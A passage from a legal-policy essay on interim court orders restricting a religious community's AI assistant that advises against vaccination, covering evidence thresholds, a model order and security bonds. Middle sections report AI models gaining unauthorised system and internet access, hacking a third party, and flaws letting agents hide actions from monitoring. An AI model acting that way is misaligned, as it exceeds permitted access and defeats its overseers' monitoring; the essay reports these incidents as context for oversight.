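Wrongful blocks can add up even when each claim is of ordinary size. Suppose ten people sue the community in turn, each with a 10% chance of being right, and each gets the vaccine answers blocked for a year. On average, nine of the ten claims will prove unfounded, so the community will spend nine years under wrongful orders. Yet every order satisfies the formula, because the nine wrongful blocks do 36 units of harm in total, while the one justified block prevents 60.

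That calculation treats each order as if it were the community's first. A tenth consecutive year under such orders is likely to hurt more than the first, because members stop relying on the assistant and its keepers become discouraged. If the claims concern different subjects, the judge may block advice on vaccines, then on diet, then on schooling. Seven or eight orders of this size would harm the community about as much as full suspension, although each looked modest when a judge made it. So a judge should estimate Hd from the combined effect of the new order and those already in force.

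A small sect with hostile neighbours could also face ten such claims every year, while a popular church might never face that many. Judges may be as suspicious of a sect's beliefs as the Texas officials were at the Yearning for Zion ranch. Cogdill (2024) argues in *The Law of Vibes* that the test for preliminary injunctions should minimise the effect of judges' biases on the outcome. The error-cost formula does badly by that standard when the threshold is very low. If the evidence against a sect supports a 4% chance and a judge who distrusts the sect reads it as 8%, she will block answers she should have left alone, and no appeal court could show she was wrong.

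### A minimum of evidence

A judge can deal with both problems by refusing to apply the formula until the claimant has produced some evidence. Bray proposes a filter of this kind, in which a claimant seeking a preliminary injunction must first show a serious question on the merits and then win on the balance of harms. The ICJ's plausibility test is a similar filter.

In a case like the parents', the minimum could be evidence that the assistant gives the advice and that at least some members acted on it in a way that puts people outside the community at risk. The size of the feared harm wouldn't count towards this minimum. The parents would meet it because they have the fall in first doses and the five members' statements. The man who predicts a national epidemic would fail until he had similar evidence. A second claimant who relied on evidence that a court had already found inadequate would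 also fail, so different claimants couldn't keep the assistant restricted for years by repeating one weak claim.

It is better to define the minimum by the kind of evidence than by a percentage, since a judge who misreads 4% as 8% could misread any percentage. But this works well only where there is ordinary evidence, such as clinic records and members' statements, which are easy enough to understand. In the collider suits, both sides had experts with published calculations, and the only experiment that could have proved the claimants right would have destroyed the world.

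The minimum also leaves some outsiders unprotected. Suppose it excludes claims with less than a 15% chance of being right, and consider a hundred claims with a 10% chance. Without the minimum, the judge would block the vaccine answers in all hundred cases. With it, she blocks none, which spares ninety innocent communities 360 units of wrongful interference but exposes outsiders in the other ten cases to 600 units of harm that the blocks would have prevented. By the formula's standard, the minimum has made things worse by 240 units.

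The balance changes if judges can't tell 10% claims from much weaker ones. Suppose some claims that look like 10% are really 1%. Blocking the answers in a 1% case does more harm than good, so the minimum is worth having if there are more than five 1% claims for every seven that really are 10%. Nobody knows the true proportion. It probably depends on how cheap it is to sue and how much neighbours dislike the community, so the case for a minimum is strongest for the least popular groups.

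A strict minimum for evidence is hardest on outsiders who can't see how the AI works, as the parents can't in the first week. It would also reward a community for keeping its assistant's conversations secret. A judge could reduce this problem by requiring less evidence to order the community to produce anonymised records about vaccination than to restrict the assistant, because producing the records would interfere less with what members can ask and hear. The parents might then meet the minimum within a few weeks, though their babies would be unprotected until then.

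## Which restriction protects outsiders at the least cost to the community?

On the first day of the case, before the parents have proved anything, a judge can order the community to keep its records. The order wouldn't prevent any infections. Without it, though, the community may rewrite its guide next week, perhaps for good reasons, and nobody could then establish what the assistant told members last spring. The other options range from testing the assistant to switching it off, roughly in order of increasing burden, although suspending one member's account would burden the community very little and that member a great deal.

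### Keeping the evidence

The order should cover every version of the guide, the assistant's settings, the name and version of the underlying model, and past conversations about vaccination. The conversations are needed as well as a copy of the system because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Storage is cheap, but the larger burden is the loss of privacy, since the community would have to keep members' questions about their children's health for longer than the members expected.

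Article 73 of the EU AI Act (as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman) requires the provider of a high-risk system to report and investigate any serious incident, such as a death. The provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Article 73 permits repairs as long as the authorities are told first. The assistant probably isn't high-risk, so the article wouldn't apply directly. A judge could still borrow its rule, which is useful here because the parents want the assistant changed immediately and the evidence preserved. The judge could let the community change the assistant the same afternoon, once an independent expert has a copy of the old version.

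Article 74 suggests a way to limit the expert's access. A regulator can obtain a high-risk system's documents and training data, but it gets the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and tests based on the other material haven't been enough. In the vaccine case, the expert could start with the guide and the assistant's answers to establish what the assistant says. To learn whether anyone acted on it, the expert would probably also need some of the members' conversations.

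### Testing, warning and asking a person first

An expert could ask the assistant several hundred questions, worded as members would word them, and count how often it advises against vaccination. This test places almost no burden on the community, but it stops harm only if someone changes the assistant in response to the results.

Tests can also miss problems. After its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour that severe. Outside evaluators sometimes find what an operator has missed. The AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*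 (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two evaluators had not verified the repairs. A judge who orders a test should therefore order another after any repair.

A warning notice does more to protect outsiders, because members see it. Whenever the assistant discusses vaccination, it could add that a court is considering a claim about this advice, that measles has reached the district and that a doctor can answer questions. Members would still hear the teaching. A convinced member will ignore the notice, and no one knows how many undecided members would call a doctor. The community may resent having to publish words it disagrees with, so the notice should stick to facts that both sides accept.

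Human approval means that the AI waits for a person to agree before it answers or acts. This works badly for ordinary answers here, because a member of the clergy would approve advice that follows the guide and a doctor would reject it. Choosing the reviewer would therefore amount to choosing between no restriction and a block. Approval makes more sense for actions. If the assistant could cancel clinic appointments, a nurse could speak to the parent before a cancellation took effect. The member would have to take a phone call, but the call might prevent a missed dose. Reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's staff sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and so used the tasks for too long.

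### Blocking one function, one place, one account or everything

Blocking one function is the least restrictive measure that removes the advice. The community would delete the passages on vaccination from the guide the assistant reads and add a filter that checks questions and answers. Members would lose the assistant's help on that subject. The filter would sometimes miss an indirect question and sometimes refuse a harmless one, such as a question about fasting with a fever.

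A judge could limit the block by place. If members live in three districts and measles has reached only one, the block might apply only to members who live there. Fewer people would lose the advice, but measles could reach the other two districts before anyone returned to court. A judge could also limit the block to protect particular people. That suits an AI that acts on identifiable individuals, as Grok did on the people in the Offlimits photographs, but it is less suited to this assistant, which never learns which baby a member will meet.

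Suspending an account, as the judge did in Doe, suits a danger that comes from one user. In the vaccine case, the danger doesn't come from any one member, and suspending the five who signed statements would punish them for coming forward. Suspension would fit if one member were using the assistant to write hundreds of messages urging parents in the next town to refuse the vaccine.

Full suspension stops every answer, including those that would get past a block. It was the worse choice in the earlier comparison because it also takes away the AI's help with fasting and mourning. A judge would have reason to order suspension if the block kept failing or the community refused to install one.

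| Measure | Who can carry it out | How the court can check |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping records | The community and any company that hosts the model | An expert holds a dated copy |
| Independent testing | An expert whom the court appoints | The expert files all questions and answers |
| Warning notice | The community | Test questions |
| Human approval | The community and an outside reviewer | A log of requests and decisions |
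| Blocking one function | The community or the hosting company | Repeated direct and indirect test questions |
| Limit by place or person | Whoever can identify the place or person | Test accounts inside and outside the limit |
| Suspending one account | Whoever runs the login system | Login records and a search for new accounts |
| Full suspension | The community or the hosting company | An attempt to log in |

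### Whose computers the assistant runs on

If the community rents a model on a company's servers, the company can filter answers, keep logs and close the account, and members can't undo any of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies can control and monitor closed models more closely than open-weight ones. The judge may have to address the order to the company as well, and a nervous company may do more than the order requires, as the company behind Replika did.

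If the assistant runs on the community's own machines, the community has to install the block itself and the judge has to rely on inspections. A filter works as long as the community leaves it on. But filters can't stop someone who holds the weights from changing the model, as *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out.

Researchers have tried to remove dangerous abilities from a model's weights so that further training cannot restore them, but the results so far are poor. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that a modest amount of further training has consistently undone the best methods, and that outside testers found much less resistance to such training than developers often claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called protections for open-weight models immature,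 and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as early-stage.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may work better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research in which this made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as methods applied after training did. But in October, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputed evidence of this kind from O'Brien and colleagues. It argues that the resistance they measured came from how they represented the model's parameters, and that filtering the data may add little or none.

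This research concerns people who set out to restore a dangerous ability, but a community under a court order may intend to obey it. According to the 2026 safety report, many users also lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. Removing knowledge from the weights would achieve very little, because the vaccine advice comes from the guide, and a member could recreate it by giving the guide's text to an ordinary model, without any training. The judge should forbid the community to offer the advice through its assistant, and not try to make the advice technically impossible.

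Nobody can recall weights that members have already copied, but a judge can forbid the community to distribute more copies or explain how to get around the block. A few determined members would still have access to the blocked advice, but most would probably use the official assistant because it is easier.

### The Trail smelter and an order that gathers facts

A judge can also write an interim order to produce evidence the case lacks. An arbitral tribunal did this in 1938 for a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes drifted over the border and damaged farmland and timber in Washington State. According to the award in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), the tribunal warned the two governments that a permanent decision that April would rest on "inadequate and unsatisfactory" data. The governments agreed to postpone it until three months after 1 October 1940.

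The tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 for damage since 1932 and set up a temporary regime for the smelter. It appointed two technical consultants, the scientists each government had earlier chosen to assist the tribunal. The smelter had to hire a meteorologist, install instruments to record sulphur dioxide and run its plant as the consultants directed. Canada paid the consultants, who could change their directions at any time.

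The consultants needed time to set up, so the tribunal imposed limits for the first summer. During two fortnights when crops and trees were especially sensitive, the smelter could emit no more than 100 tons of sulphur a day. It also had to cut its emissions to 5 tons an hour if a recorder between the smelter and the border showed more than one part per million of sulphur dioxide for an hour in daylight when the air was humid. The cut lasted until the reading fell by half. The tribunal gave its final decision in March 1941. The case ended with compensation from Canada and restrictions on the smelter's emissions, according to EBSCO's *Arbitration Affirms National Responsibility for Pollution*.

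A judge could use much of this design in the vaccine case. The community would find it harder to dismiss two experts as hostile if it had chosen one of them. A trigger tied to measles cases would tighten the order only when babies are in danger. But the tribunal had already found that the smelter caused damage, and Canada had agreed by treaty to carry out its decision. Money could also pay for a crop lost during the trial period. The consultants could suspend the summer limits if these interfered with an investigation, but no judge should let the vaccine advice resume during an outbreak to test its effect.

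The community is too small to get the facts by blocking the advice for a randomly chosen half of members and comparing vaccination in the two halves. It has about 240 births a year, so each half would have about 120 children due for a first dose. Even if the assistant caused the whole fall from 85% to 76%, the gap between the halves would be nine points, with a margin of error of about ten. Members also talk to each other, so the advice would reach both halves. Records and interviews are still the better source, and the interviews should include parents who skipped an appointment.

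### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

Two AI companies restricted parts of their own work in 2026 and resumed it in stages. No court or regulator ordered these pauses, and each company decided when to start again. The pauses are therefore evidence of what an operator can do in practice, but not of what a judge may order.

After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research where they could run code or reach the internet. OpenAI reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also halted reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Smaller training runs continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

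One of OpenAI's new rules would suit a court order. When monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems, repaired the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It still restricts the models, which now practise on stored web pages instead of the live internet, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live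 internet*.

Anthropic's summer pause was also partial, stopping outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and some higher-risk training. By 31 August the evaluations and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk training environments still awaited manual review. In the spring, Anthropic had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them.

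Anthropic is now in another voluntary pause, having postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that no incident prompted the delay, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes a passage of Amodei's essay that gives the main reasons as better security for the model's weights and better alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research continues and that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

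A court could copy the method of stopping the riskiest activity first and restarting each part once it passes a test. It would need a different test, though, with conditions that someone outside the community can measure. A company that pauses its own work can restart when it is satisfied, but the parents have no reason to rely on the community's judgment of its own assistant.

### A model order for the vaccine case

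This draft assumes the evidence from the earlier example, where there is measles in the district. It also assumes that the community runs the assistant on its own machines and that the law lets a judge restrict the assistant's answers. A real order would also need an end date.

1. The community shall not let its assistant advise anyone against measles vaccination. When a member asks about the vaccine, the assistant shall say that a court has temporarily barred it from advising on the subject, and give the local clinic's number. This order does not cover other subjects, the printed guide, or anything that clergy and members say themselves.
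2. Before changing the assistant, the community shall give the court's two experts a sealed copy of the guide, the settings and the model. It shall keep all conversations about vaccination and tell the experts about every later change before making it.
3. Every two weeks the experts shall put 300 direct and indirect questions about vaccination to the assistant. The assistant passes if no more than three answers advise against the vaccine. The community shall correct any such answer within two days.
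4. If the assistant fails two tests in a row, the community shall stop it from answering any question about children's health until it passes. If the community knowingly offers members a version without the block, the parents may apply for full suspension.
5. If the district goes 42 days without a new measles case, a warning notice shall replace the block. If measles returns, the community shall restore the block within 24 hours.
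6. Within eight weeks the experts shall report how many members asked about vaccination. They shall also interview members who agree to take part, and report how many changed their decision because of an answer. If the experts find little or no influence, the community may apply at once to have the block lifted.

The third paragraph allows a few failures because language models make mistakes, which the Amsterdam order against Grok made no allowance for. An assistant that gives the forbidden advice in 0.5% of its answers would pass a test about 93% of the time, while one that gives it in 3% would pass about 2% of the time. The parents may rightly object that even 0.5% will reach somebody, but a limit of zero would sooner or later put an honest community in breach.

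Health authorities commonly declare a measles outbreak over after 42 days without a new case. The parents could fairly call this too short, since a member who puts off the vaccine during a quiet spell is unprotected when the virus comes back. A more cautious judge might keep the block until first-dose coverage had returned to 85%. But if the preacher caused the fall, coverage might never recover, and the community would stay under the order because of something its assistant didn't do.

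Someone also has to pay the experts. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, Canada paid them after the tribunal had found that the smelter caused damage. A judge who has not yet ruled against the community has less reason to make it pay the full cost, and the parents may be unable to pay half.

If the assistant ran on a company's servers, the company might refuse to hand over a copy of its model, and the experts would then have to work from saved conversations and repeated tests. In the United States, the rule against prior restraint might rule out the first paragraph altogether. A judge could probably still order the records and the interviews, which would help the parents prove their case but would not protect their babies in the meantime.

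## What protects a community from a mistaken order?

The judge in the vaccine case could reason sensibly and still be wrong. If she grants the block whenever the claim has a 40% chance of being right, six in ten such orders will restrain a community over an invalid claim. Courts protect against such mistakes by hearing the community first, making the claimant promise compensation, and reviewing or ending the order. Sometimes they let the community's own tribunal decide. All of these protections take time or money, which the parents are short of.

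### A hearing before the order

An American federal judge can't issue a preliminary injunction without notice to the other side. Rule 65 of the federal civil rules allows a temporary restraining order without notice, but only if sworn facts show that the claimant would suffer irreparable harm before the defendant could respond. The claimant's lawyer must also explain why the court shouldn't wait. The order lasts at most 14 days, unless the judge finds good reason to extend it for the same period or the defendant agrees to a longer extension. The defendant can ask the judge to lift it after giving the claimant two days' notice. English judges also want a good reason for not giving notice, and a claimant who appears alone must tell the court about facts that help the absent side.

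These limits don't stop claimants from using such orders on a large scale. Popovski (2024), in *Working Out Damages for Wrongful Enjoinment*, describes a patent owner that sued 163 defendants over the design of a buckle on exercise equipment. The patent owner obtained a restraining order without notice and later dropped the case, leaving a judge to work out how wrongly restrained defendants could recover damages.

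Secrecy makes sense when a warning would let the defendant defeat the order. The parents might fear that the community will delete old conversations, so a judge could order it, without notice, to keep its records. That reason doesn't apply to the block on vaccine advice, because the assistant has given that advice for a year and telling the community about a hearing doesn't make the advice more dangerous.

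The judge could therefore give three days' notice. On the earlier figures, the block prevents about 24 units of expected harm a year, so a three-day delay would expose the outsiders to about 0.2 units. The delay would expose them to more during an outbreak, because most of the year's danger might fall within a few weeks.

### Who speaks for the community?

Notice is useful only if it reaches people who will act on it. The U.S. Supreme Court case *National Farmers Union Ins. Cos. v. Crow Tribe* (1985) began when a motorcycle hit a Crow boy in a school car park on the tribe's reservation in Montana. He sued the school district in the Crow Tribal Court. The chairman of the school board received the court papers but, for unexplained reasons, told nobody. The district didn't appear, and within a month the court ordered it to pay $153,000.

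The same could happen to a congregation if the parents' lawyer gave the papers only to one elderly official. The lawyer should notify several officers, and the judge could have the assistant show the hearing date to every member who opens it. Neither step would burden the parents much.

Members who learn of the case may disagree about it, and some, like the man in Doe, could lose access to something without anyone asking them. The judge needs to know what different members would lose or gain, and she could learn this from written statements without deciding which faction truly speaks for the community.

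Some members will speak only anonymously, and the leaders can fairly object that they can't question an anonymous witness. An independent lawyer could interview members privately and report to both sides. If that took two weeks, the judge could impose the block first and read the report before renewing it, so the babies wouldn't have to wait for protection.

An outsider's case may be the only chance dissenters in some communities get to be heard. Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico, challenged a rule that denied membership to the children of women who married outside the tribe but not to the children of men who did. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that she couldn't sue the tribe over it in federal court. Someone in her position might still give evidence in an outsider's case.

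### Should the community's own court go first?

The Crow court's rules gave the school district 30 days to ask the court to set the judgment aside. The district and its insurer went to a federal judge instead, and he barred the tribe from enforcing the judgment because he thought the tribal court had no power over a non-Indian in such a case.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with that approach. It held that federal courts can decide whether a tribal court has exceeded its powers, but only after the tribal court has had a full opportunity to consider the question and correct any errors. Lawyers call this rule exhaustion of tribal remedies. The justices reasoned that Congress supports tribal self-government, that the tribal court would assemble a record of the facts, and that federal judges would benefit from its explanation.

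The Court listed three exceptions to the rule that a non-member must go to the tribal court first. They apply if the tribe is asserting its power in bad faith or to harass, if the case plainly violates an express limit on the tribal court's jurisdiction, or if the non-member would have no adequate opportunity to challenge that jurisdiction there. In 1997 the Court added a fourth, for cases in which the tribal court so plainly lacks power over a non-member that going there would only cause delay.

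An outsider will object that the community is judging its own case. An insurer raised the risk of local bias in *Iowa Mut. Ins. Co. v. LaPlante* (1987). The U.S. Supreme Court answered that a federal statute protects non-Indians from unfair treatment in tribal courts, and that a federal court can later review whether the tribal court had jurisdiction. That review gives little help to an outsider who fears a biased finding of fact, because if the tribal court had jurisdiction, its decision on the merits normally stands.

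Lawyers and tribal judges have complained about the exhaustion rule from opposite sides. *Exhaustion of Tribal Remedies* (2016), a law firm's paper, argues that federal courts apply the rule mechanically and that it needs direction. The Crow Tribal Courts (2000) complained that a federal judge had prematurely pre-empted their review of their own jurisdiction, then paused their case until a federal appeal court had ruled.

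A national judge wouldn't have to apply this rule to the religious community. Federal law recognises tribes as governments, whereas a congregation's tribunal has authority only over people who accept it, and the parents never accepted its authority. Also, the school district was a defendant in the tribe's court, while the parents would be suing the community.

If the community were a tribe, Williams v. Lee (1959) would be a closer precedent. In that case a non-Indian trader on the Navajo reservation sued a Navajo couple in Arizona's courts over unpaid debts, and the Supreme Court held that the claim belonged in the tribal court. The parents would answer that their babies live in the next town, and the tribe would reply that the assistant gives its advice on the reservation. The tribe might also claim immunity, because tribes generally can't be sued without their consent, and that could leave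 the parents with no court to hear their claim.

Waiting for another court can take years. The school district went to federal court in November 1982, and in June 1985 the Supreme Court sent the parties back to the tribe's court with the damages claim still unresolved. By then the tribe had seized the school's computers and a truck, and only temporary stays kept them from being sold. After a similar delay, a baby in the vaccine case would be about three years old.

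A judge can protect the babies and still respect the community's tribunal by imposing the narrow block now and giving the tribunal two months to examine the dispute and propose its own restriction. Leaving the advice unrestricted for those two months would expose the outsiders to about 4 units of expected harm and spare the community about 0.4. Members may be less likely to run forbidden copies at home if the restriction comes from their own elders rather than from the judge.

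### Security

Rule 65(c) directs American judges to require security from the claimant before issuing an interim injunction. The security should cover the costs and damages of a wrongly restrained defendant, and its amount usually limits what the defendant can recover. In England, the claimant instead promises the court to pay for the defendant's losses if the court later decides that the claimant should. This promise, called an undertaking in damages, normally has no upper limit, but the defendant can recover only what the claimant is able to pay.

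Both arrangements suit businesses. In Takeda v. West-Ward, a dispute over gout medicines, a judge kept an emergency order in force during an appeal and increased the bond by $500,000 a day. The bond had reached $46 million when the order ended in January 2015, according to Justia. The restrained companies then sought the profits they would have made by reaching the market first.

Even a business can struggle to collect on a bond after a mistaken order. Chicago IP Litigation's *Court Denies TRO Bond Damages Without Prejudice for Insufficient Proof* (2026) describes a Chinese tool seller whose funds were frozen by a restraining order issued without notice. The judge later refused a preliminary injunction and accepted that the seller was entitled to damages from the claimant's $10,000 bond. She awarded nothing because the seller hadn't proved its lost profits well enough for her to estimate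 them, but it could try again. FindLaw's *OTR Wheel Engineering, Inc. v. West Worldwide Services, Inc* reports a dispute between two tyre businesses in which a trial judge accepted that an injunction pending appeal had been wrongful but still refused the restrained company's claim on a cash bond.

A congregation would have a harder time proving its losses than the tool seller, because its assistant makes no profits. It could claim the cost of a telephone line on which clergy answered questions during the order. It couldn't put a convincing price on the harm to the mother who didn't know about the line and made her decision without guidance.

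If the judge demanded a $200,000 bond, though, the parents would have to drop their request however strong their evidence was. She can avoid this by setting a nominal bond, as Judge Lin did for Anthropic. In Allen v. Jambo Holdings (1980), the English Court of Appeal let a widow on legal aid stop an aircraft from leaving the country, although her undertaking was worth little. Lord Denning saw no reason to refuse a poor claimant an order that a rich one would get. But a nominal bond or a weak undertaking leaves the community with almost no security, and it may have none if a public authority brings the case. Rule 65(c) exempts the federal government, and English courts often excuse public bodies that are enforcing the law.

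In the vaccine case, a nominal bond from the parents is probably right for a narrow block. If a wealthy campaign group is paying for the parents' lawsuit, the judge could ask the group for more.

### Who should pay for a mistake?

In *Legal Uncertainty, Economic Efficiency, and the Preliminary Injunction Doctrine* (2005), Brooks and Schwartz argue that payments should do more than compensate. (Richard Brooks is not the Brooks who objects to balancing harms before trial.) Their premise is that someone with uncertain legal rights enjoys the full benefit of his conduct but discounts the harm to others by the chance that he is entitled to cause it.

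In a simplified example, a cooperative's AI runs irrigation pumps that earn the cooperative $100,000 a season and cost a neighbouring farmer $150,000 in lost crops. The farmer has a 30% chance of winning in court. The cooperative expects to pay $45,000 (30% of $150,000), so it keeps the pumps running even though they do more harm than good.

Now suppose the farmer can have the pumps stopped, but must pay the cooperative's $100,000 loss if her claim fails. Her claim has a 70% chance of failing, so the order has an expected cost to her of $70,000. Without the order, she has a 70% chance of an unrecoverable $150,000 loss, an expected loss of $105,000, so she asks for it. If her crops were worth only $80,000, her expected loss would be $56,000 and she would let the pumps run, which is also the better result overall. The choice is now made by someone who has reason to count all of the harm, instead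 of someone who ignores part of it. Brooks and Schwartz think this describes much of what courts already do, although judges don't explain their rulings this way.

The scheme works only if the claimant can pay and money can repair the harm. The parents can't pay, and they can't accept that money would repair harm to their babies. Even wealthier families would each hope that another took the risk, because one order protects every baby in the district. The community also has reason to object, because a rich opponent of its religion could treat the payment as the price of silencing its assistant. Brooks's *Legal Uncertainty and Interlocutory Remedies* later applied the argument to people who had contracts with each other, but the parents and the community had none.

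*Remedies for Wrongfully-Issued Preliminary Injunctions* (Grosskopf and Medina, 2009) proposes that a claimant who obtained a mistaken order hand over what it gained from the order instead of paying for what the defendant lost. They argue that this does more to limit irreparable harm to society and gives claimants better incentives when deciding whether to apply. This rule would work well against a company that had the community's assistant suspended and then sold members its own. The company would lose its profits from the suspension, so it would have little reason to seek one on a weak claim.

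The parents would owe nothing under this rule, because they make no money from the block. The rule therefore wouldn't discourage them from going to court, but it also wouldn't compensate the community. It wouldn't deter someone who sued out of hostility either, because his gain would be satisfaction rather than money, and a court can't make him give that up.

Money is probably the wrong remedy for most of the community's loss. If the claim fails, the judge could have her finding sent to everyone who received notice of the order, including the clinic and the local newspaper. That would repair some of the damage to the community's reputation at little cost to the parents. There is also a case for paying the community's measurable costs from public funds, since the order protects the district's health.

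### An order with an end date

The tuna order ended only when arbitrators found that they had no jurisdiction, and under Article 81 of the AI Act a country must withdraw its measure only if the Commission finds it unjustified. In both cases, the restriction continues until someone makes a decision that ends it, whereas an order with an end date expires unless the claimant justifies it again.

Under the model order, the experts report after eight weeks, so the block could expire after twelve, leaving a month for both sides to read the report and for the judge to hold a hearing. The parents would have to renew their case with the evidence then available, and could no longer say that they hadn't seen the records. Since the block is worth having if the chance that the claim is true is above about 6%, an inconclusive report shouldn't be enough to end it during an outbreak, but a report that found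 almost no influence on members might be.

Because the order expires unless renewed, the parents may have to pay a lawyer for up to four renewals before a judgment at twelve months. If the lawyer misses a date, the advice returns. The judge could reduce that risk by letting the order continue for up to two weeks after a timely renewal request while she decides. Under the model order, the community can apply to end the order before it expires, as soon as the experts find little influence.

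### Does the first ruling influence the last?

The judge who reviews the block will often be the one who imposed it. Lynch (2014), in *The Lock-In Effect of Preliminary Injunctions*, argues that people who revisit a decision tend to stick to it, particularly if it led to losses that nobody can recover. He is mainly concerned with refusals. If the judge refused the block and a baby then died of measles, ruling for the parents at trial would mean admitting she could have prevented the death, so she would have a strong motive to believe her first view of the evidence was right.

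This form of lock-in helps the community, but the same psychology could hurt it if a judge wrongly grants an order. A judge who has kept advice from 20,000 people for a year may not want to learn that she did so for nothing. Lynch's argument supports this only by extension, and the pressure is probably weaker when nobody has died.

The evidence for lock-in comes mostly from economics and psychology, not from comparisons of judges' early and final rulings. Cogdill tries to connect this evidence to courts using Marouf, Kagan and Gill's study of 1,646 immigration appeals. In about half of the appeals that eventually succeeded, judges had earlier refused to postpone the person's deportation. Cogdill infers that the true error rate is higher, because some judges will have stood by a mistaken first view and rejected the appeal.

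The study shows that early refusals can be badly wrong. It doesn't show lock-in, and it gives some evidence against it, because all of these people won after an early refusal. The figure doesn't mean that half of all refusals were mistaken, since it leaves out people who lost both the early ruling and the appeal. To measure lock-in, researchers would need to compare cases in which the same judge made the final decision with similar cases in which a different judge did.

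Lynch would require only serious questions on the merits, so that judges don't commit themselves to a prediction. But the lower threshold would also lead to more wrongful grants.

### How often are early rulings wrong?

Searches found no count of how often courts later reverse preliminary injunctions or reject the claims behind them. The closest figure is in Law Street Media's *Report Reveals High Bar for Preliminary Injunctions*, which reports that federal judges refused 63% of requests outright in a set of more than 12,000 orders. That figure covers only first-stage rulings and doesn't measure how often they were right.

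The rate at which final rulings reverse interim ones would be hard to interpret. Cogdill notes that only about 1% of federal civil cases end in a trial, so most interim rulings are never tested at trial. Eric Brooks (2023) points out that judges are often unsure of the merits even after a final hearing, so a different final result doesn't prove that the interim ruling was a mistake.

Settlements may also hide wrongful refusals of interim orders more often than wrongful grants. Kim's *Preliminary Injunctions, Settlement, and Error-Locking* uses an economic model to find that a refusal weakens the claimant, who then accepts a poor settlement, so nobody discovers that the refusal was wrong. A claimant who wins an order is more likely to reject a settlement, and the trial can then correct a wrongful grant. This should reassure the community somewhat, but only if it can afford to reach trial.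 A small congregation that has spent its savings on the interim hearing might settle a case it would have won.

As an easy precaution, the judge could write down at the start what she doesn't know, such as whether the preacher caused the fall in vaccinations. She could then change her mind later without having to retract anything she wrote. A different judge could also hear the trial, but would need time to read the file, and a small court may not have a second judge available. The delay would mostly affect the community if the block stayed in force in the meantime, or the parents if the first judge had refused it.
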